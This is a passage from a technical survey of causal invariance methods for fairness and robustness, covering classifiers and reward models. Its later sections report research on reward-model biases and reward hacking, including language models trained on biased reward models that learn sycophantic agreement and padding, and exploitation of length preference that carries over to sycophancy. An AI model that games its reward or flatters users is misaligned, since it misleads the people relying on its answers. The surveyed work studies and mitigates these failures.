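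Silva also rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness always implies parity. The implication holds in the simplest graph, where the attribute influences the other measurements and nothing confounds them. But counterfactual fairness also allows a predictor to use causes of the protected attribute. For example, age influences whether someone has a disability. A prediction based only on age is counterfactually fair with respect to disability, because a disability does not change anyone's age, but the average prediction differs between disabled and non-disabled people.

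Rosenblatt and Witter tested methods from Kusner and colleagues on data about law students. One method predicts from the parts of grades and test scores that race and gender do not explain. Its predictions should have been counterfactually fair, but their distribution differed between groups ($p \approx 6 \times 10^{-15}$). Silva correctly answers that a method based on a wrong causal model reveals nothing about the definition, but the test still shows that something was wrong with the model. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) uses parity in the same way. In the paper's causal models without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies parity, so a valid test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. The paper adds that parity is subject to Simpson's paradox in the Berkeley data, so passing the test would be weak evidence of fairness.

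Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a middle position. They assume that the association between the protected attribute and the label is purely spurious, that nothing confounds the attribute, and that faithfulness holds. The causal graph then determines which statistical condition, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness:

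- Parity, if the attribute distorts the recorded label. For example, race might affect whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits one.
- Equalized odds, if the attribute and the label both affect who is in the data.
- Calibration ($Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$), if the attribute and the predictors both affect who is in the data. Calibration means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label in every group.

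Faithfulness is the questionable assumption here. It rules out exact cancellations, such as those in the spelling example and in Silva's test scores. That may be reasonable for a model that happens to satisfy parity. But training a model to satisfy parity favors anything that produces the independence, whether real invariance or a cancellation, so an exact cancellation would be no more a coincidence than it was for the thermostat.

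### Invariance and new data

Suppose we do have an invariant model. Veitch and colleagues also ask whether it will predict well elsewhere. They call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in how examples are selected. Their theorem compares all invariant models by squared error or cross-entropy, two common measures of prediction error. It states that the best invariant model in the training population is also the best invariant model in any compatible one, if one of three conditions holds:

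- The data is anti-causal.
- The data is causal with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The data is causal with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of $X_Z^{\perp}$ and the confounder on the label add up.

The proof for anti-causal data uses Bayes' rule. The best invariant model predicts from $P(Y \mid X_Z^{\perp})$, which is proportional to $P(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and neither factor differs between compatible populations. Suppose "a waste of two hours" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones in every genre. If half of the reviews are negative, a review with this phrase is negative with probability $0.20/0.21 \approx 0.95$, however the ratings are divided among genres. The probability would be lower if fewer reviews were negative, as with the diagnoses in the two towns, but the theorem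 assumes each label's share stays the same.

The requirement that effects add up is also important. Suppose experts find only technical reviews helpful and beginners find only non-technical ones helpful. Experts also write more negative reviews, so expertise confounds sentiment and helpfulness. In both groups, half of the reviews are technical. If 90% of the reviews in the training data come from a website for experts, the best invariant model predicts that only technical reviews are helpful. It is right 90% of the time on that data, but would be right only 10% of the time in a population with 10% experts. The model never used sentiment, and half of the reviews are helpful in both populations, but its accuracy falls because the relation between technical content and helpfulness has reversed.

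Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the analysis to cases where $Z$ is unknown. They discuss a program that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs from 11 clinics in Thailand, which differed in lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops. They prove that when the confounding between such factors and the label changes, the causal graphs fall into three families, each with a different stable quantity. In anti-causal data, $P(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y)$ is stable. If the confounder affects the label directly, as expertise does, only $P(X_Z^{\perp})$ is stable, which does not guarantee good predictions. In the remaining family, $X_Z^{\perp}$ consists of the direct causes of the label, and $P(Y \mid X_Z^{\perp})$ is stable, so a model can rely on it in every domain.

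So far the comparison has covered only invariant models. A model that is not invariant can do better than all of them, even in every compatible population, if $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ contains useful information, as it did when the text was a single number. If the association is purely spurious, however, the best invariant model also has the smallest worst-case error of any model. Suppose a review reveals nothing except its genre, and most comedies but few horror films are good. A model that predicts from genre does worse than guessing in a population where this pattern is reversed, as the program that used only the dish did. The theorem also requires every value of $Z$ to occur with at least two different labels. If the training population had no bad comedies at all, selecting from it could not produce a population in which most comedies were bad.

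A worst-case guarantee is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict how a model will do in a particular new population. If 60% of comedies and 40% of horror films were good in the new population, the genre model would still do better than guessing. Anthis and Veitch prove a stronger result for a new population without the selection that distorted the training data. In that population, the best invariant model has the lowest error of all models if the selection depended on the predictors, or if it depended on the label and the share of each label stays the same. They have no such guarantee for wrongly recorded labels. For example, a model trained on prosecuted crimes learns to predict prosecutions, and making it invariant to race does not reveal who committed unreported crimes.

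## What experiments show when models are trained or tested by each criterion

A model can satisfy its independence signature without being invariant, so only experiments can show whether training it to satisfy the signature makes it less sensitive to an attribute. Researchers have tested this on text classifiers and, more recently, on reward models, which score language models' answers.

### Penalties on dependence

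Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$. This marginal penalty pushes the model towards $f(X) \perp Z$. A conditional penalty computes this distance separately for each label and sums the results, which pushes the model towards $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

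One experiment used an invented attribute, $Z$, so that an edit could change it and nothing else. Each review in a large set of Amazon clothing reviews received a random $Z$, which determined the marker added to two very common words. For example, "the" became "thexxxxx" if $Z = 1$. Swapping the markers produces the exact counterfactual review. Reviews were then selected so that $Z$ matched the rating (positive or negative) only 30% of the time, which made the markers predict the rating without affecting it.

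The reviewers wrote the text to explain their rating, so the data is anti-causal and the conditional penalty matches it. With this penalty, swapping the markers changed the predicted label in only 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and using it to make the model's probabilities insensitive to the markers greatly reduced accuracy. This loss is unavoidable because 30% of the reviews with $Z = 1$ were positive, compared with 70% of those with $Z = 0$, so a model whose predicted labels are independent of $Z$ must mislabel at least 20% of the reviews.

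A meaningless marker is about the easiest attribute to ignore, so Veitch and colleagues also tested sentiment, using the star rating as a stand-in for it. The model predicted whether a review had received many "helpful" votes in the causal version, and whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal version. They tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa. These edits are crude, because a random adjective may not suit its noun and other words still express the old sentiment.

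In both versions, the matching penalty reduced the effect of the edits on the model's predictions. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the edits, much as enforcing the wrong independence forced the film model to recognise comedies.

The penalties also affected accuracy on new data. In training, the label matched the sentiment 30% of the time, and the researchers varied this share in the test sets. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the share rose, and in the causal version it was worse than chance when the share was 80%. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set but lost less accuracy when the share changed. In the causal version, the researchers created the association by requiring a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The rating therefore directly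 affected the label, which is a weakness because the two were only supposed to be correlated.

The last test used MNLI, a natural language inference data set in which negation words often accompany contradictions. Veitch and colleagues grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the group where it was lowest, while slightly lowering overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label, so accuracy in the worst group was zero.

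The conditional penalty allows a model's output to depend on negation, a necessary feature to which full invariance would be undesirable. For example, a model that labels every pair of sentences correctly satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, even though its output depends on "not". The MNLI result is therefore good evidence that the penalty reduces overreliance on negation, but it provides little evidence about invariance.

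### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi and colleagues used the same data set to compare two necessary features, negation and word overlap, with an irrelevant one, "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. Word overlap means that most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The researchers added "!!" to some hypotheses and removed it from others, until 25% of the examples had it and 90% of those were neutral. To check the classification, they had a language model replace each feature in 20 random examples and labelled the results themselves. They estimated the probability of necessity at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for "!!".

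They then split the examples by whether they had a feature and balanced the labels within each group, so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on one group and tested it on the other. When the feature was "!!", accuracy was similar in both groups. But a model trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments.

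This is partly because the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. The groups with and without "!!" differed in nothing else, so the comparison was bound to favour "!!". The comparison still shows that balancing a feature is not enough to make a model work equally well with and without it.

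Joshi and colleagues also tried to delete features from the model's internal representation of a text. They repeatedly trained a simple classifier to detect the feature, then removed the direction the classifier used. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, but accuracy on non-entailment examples with high overlap fell sharply. Deleting "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy.

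Balancing the data, by contrast, leaves necessary features in the representation. The clearest evidence comes from a small artificial task in which the inputs were sequences of ten numbers and the label depended on whether the first two were equal. In one version, the number 2 was irrelevant, and it became harder to detect inside the trained network as its correlation with the label fell. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, as "wasn't" does in the balanced grammar, and it remained easy to detect even at zero correlation.

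The results on MNLI were less consistent. Balancing the data by leaving out examples made "!!" much harder to detect, and its score for ease of detection fell from 47.6 to 10.2. The score for overlap stayed at about 3.5. Two methods that adjust the training objective instead left "!!" nearly as easy to detect as before.

Testing a model on a necessary feature means varying the words around it, and the result can depend heavily on which words are chosen. RoBERTa-large, trained on ordinary MNLI data, was right on only 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS, a challenge set in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but on 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments from MNLI itself. Both tests are meant to show whether a model treats overlap as proof of entailment, but HANS also requires understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were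 helped by the managers".

### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and developers then train language models to produce answers with high scores. If longer answers get higher scores, length itself may raise the score, or longer answers may be better in other ways. Reber and colleagues tested their double-rewrite estimate of the effect of an attribute such as length, which compares two rewrites of an answer, against two simpler estimates. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original answer with one rewrite, and the naive estimate is the difference in average score between answers with and without the attribute.

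The researchers first tested an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. In one example, GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting a review to start with a consonant, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, was correctly zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

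In another test, they estimated the effect of length on a program that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They kept the program the same but changed the sample, raising the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%. As this share grew, the naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A statistical association between an attribute and a model's output can therefore change a great deal without any change in the model.

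For several leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also examined a model whose developers had tried to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. The improvement was smaller by the double-rewrite estimate than it had seemed.

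The right estimate of length's effect on the score is hard to determine. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, so part of the correlation reflects quality. A language model told to lengthen an answer and "change nothing else" has to add either information or padding, which can affect the score differently.

Rewriting twice also fails when the attribute makes no sense for the text. One example was a neutral question about whether somebody wanted to fold clothes to the same size. Rewriting it to be positive and then negative produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The second rewrite cannot cancel this error, because the error depends on the direction of the rewriting. Reber and colleagues deal with such cases by reading the rewrites and using only data sets where the attribute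 is well defined.

### Associations and effects in the same reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured both the correlations in reward models' training data and the effects of rewriting. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. UIF would require 50% in both cases.

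The researchers then used double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and asked people and four reward models to choose between them. When that feature was list formatting, people preferred lists more strongly than in the training data, and the reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. So although lists violate UIF, their correlation with preference does not seem spurious in the causal sense, because adding a list often changes which answer people prefer.

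Jargon's correlation with people's choices was lower in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, and the reward models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. Someone who looked only at the training data would have worried more about lists, although jargon was the real problem.

Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choice of answer in the rewritten pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but features also occur together in the training data, so a model's preference for one feature may come from its association with another. The test also used only 100 rewritten pairs per feature, all answering single questions in English.

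Even a capable language model often cannot tell from observed differences in reward what caused them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked which properties explained why a reward model had scored one higher. They then had another language model add each property to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, both scores moved in the predicted direction for only 35% to 38% of the explanations. If each score had moved up or down at random, the figure would have been 25%.

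He and colleagues trained smaller language models on the results of such edits, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. They rewrote each answer only once, so some explanations may have failed because the rewrite also changed something else.

### Invariance penalties for reward models

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the penalties of Veitch and colleagues. The marginal penalty compares scores across bins of an attribute such as length. The conditional penalty does this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

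To test the penalties on sycophancy, they used prompts in which a user asks a question and tentatively suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred reply 80% of the time and to the rejected reply the other 20%. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 replies to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, 92.67% of prompts got the phrase in all 50 replies. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

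In their causal diagram, the text influences people's preferences, and Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition from it. The better result of the conditional penalty may therefore look like evidence against the theory. But in this data set the researchers added the phrase according to which reply was preferred, so the label influenced the text. For such anti-causal data, the conditional penalty is the matching one. (The answer suggested in the prompts was also correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment tested whether a language model would drop a habitual phrase, not whether it would stop agreeing with mistakes.)

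The theory explains less in their experiments on classifying review sentiment. They altered the training data so that every positive review involved a certain concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, then the size of the remaining bias (zero is best), both averaged over three concepts.

| Reviews | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
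|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70%, bias 13.9 | 98%, bias 3.8 | 99%, bias 0.6 |
| IMDb | 74%, bias 18.2 | 88%, bias 11.7 | 58%, bias 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67%, bias 9.9 | 65%, bias 2.3 | 82%, bias 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always left the least bias, but on IMDb the resulting model performed little better than chance. A model that makes little use of the text can easily have low bias. There is also no obvious difference in causal structure that would make the marginal penalty better for film reviews and the conditional one better for shoe reviews. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between bias and performance to future work.

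Their discrimination test comes closer to testing invariance directly, because it takes descriptions of decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and varies only the person's age, race and gender. The average influence of these attributes was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one.

An uncorrected reward model can do worse than chance when a pattern in its training data changes. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) varied how strongly sycophancy and certain concepts were associated with the better answer. An ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47% for sycophancy and 31% for concepts, compared with 49% for random scores.

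### Training on edited examples

Researchers can also train a model on edited examples instead of penalising dependence. Veitch and colleagues see an advantage in enforcing invariance itself rather than just its signature. But they warn that edited texts can be hard to obtain and that models may not generalise well from them. They cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman, in which adding edited examples to SNLI did not improve generalisation. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of variety in edits that don't target a particular feature.

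Bharadwaj and colleagues edited training data to target particular features. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' choices differed from people's in 32.5% of cases on average, down from 39.4%. The disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models favoured lists no more than people did and favoured sycophantic answers less.

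This kind of edit can overcorrect, because only the worse answer in every new pair has the feature, so the feature perfectly predicts rejection. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to lower the score of any answer with a list, whereas an invariant model would ignore the list. In terms of UIF, the edits replace the original correlation with one in the opposite direction.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. In some pairs, an edit makes the answer better or worse in a way that matters, which teaches the model to respond to quality. Other pairs differ only in irrelevant respects and are treated as ties, because invariance requires both answers to get the same score.

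To test whether the edits help beyond providing more training data, He et al. compared edited pairs with the same number of ordinary pairs. Their edits also added superficial features, such as padding or an overconfident tone, to rejected answers. They report the percentage of correct choices on two benchmarks for superficial biases.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Edited data |
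|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The edited data always gave better results than ordinary data, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement. Without this comparison, the edits would have seemed more effective than they were. Neither kind of data made much difference for Skywork, which was the best of the three to begin with.

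*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains from training on edited pairs. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 percentage points on three benchmarks, but one model got worse on two of them.

They did better by changing only the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of internal values $h$. For each attribute, they estimated the direction $C$ in which these values vary together with the attribute, and reduced the weights along it:

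$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\, C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new score has zero covariance with the measured attribute in the data used to estimate $C$. The correction is therefore statistical, and zero covariance is a weaker condition than even marginal independence. Liu and colleagues did use rewritten answers to identify which internal values represent an attribute such as length. A separate term in their method captures changes common to all rewrites, which serves a similar purpose to rewriting twice.

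The average gains were 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest came from a test in which style conflicts with people's preferences. The original models were right only 33% of the time on this test, so a model that unfairly marked down the style would also have scored higher. Training language models with a corrected reward model provides stronger evidence. The rate of unnecessary verbosity fell from 0.74 with the original reward model to 0.58 with the corrected one for one language model, and from 0.70 to 0.55 for another. Another AI system judged the first model's answers to be slightly better with the corrected reward model and the second's to be about the same.

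Removing a direction can also make a bias worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the direction that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. It measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to the user's wrong one. This rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on a different set.

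A possible reason is that attributes are entangled inside reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research by Beigi and colleagues in which answers exploiting a preference for length had nearly the same internal representations as answers exploiting a preference for sycophancy. A language model trained to exploit one of these preferences also exploited the other more. If attributes are entangled, correcting for one will often change how the reward model treats others.
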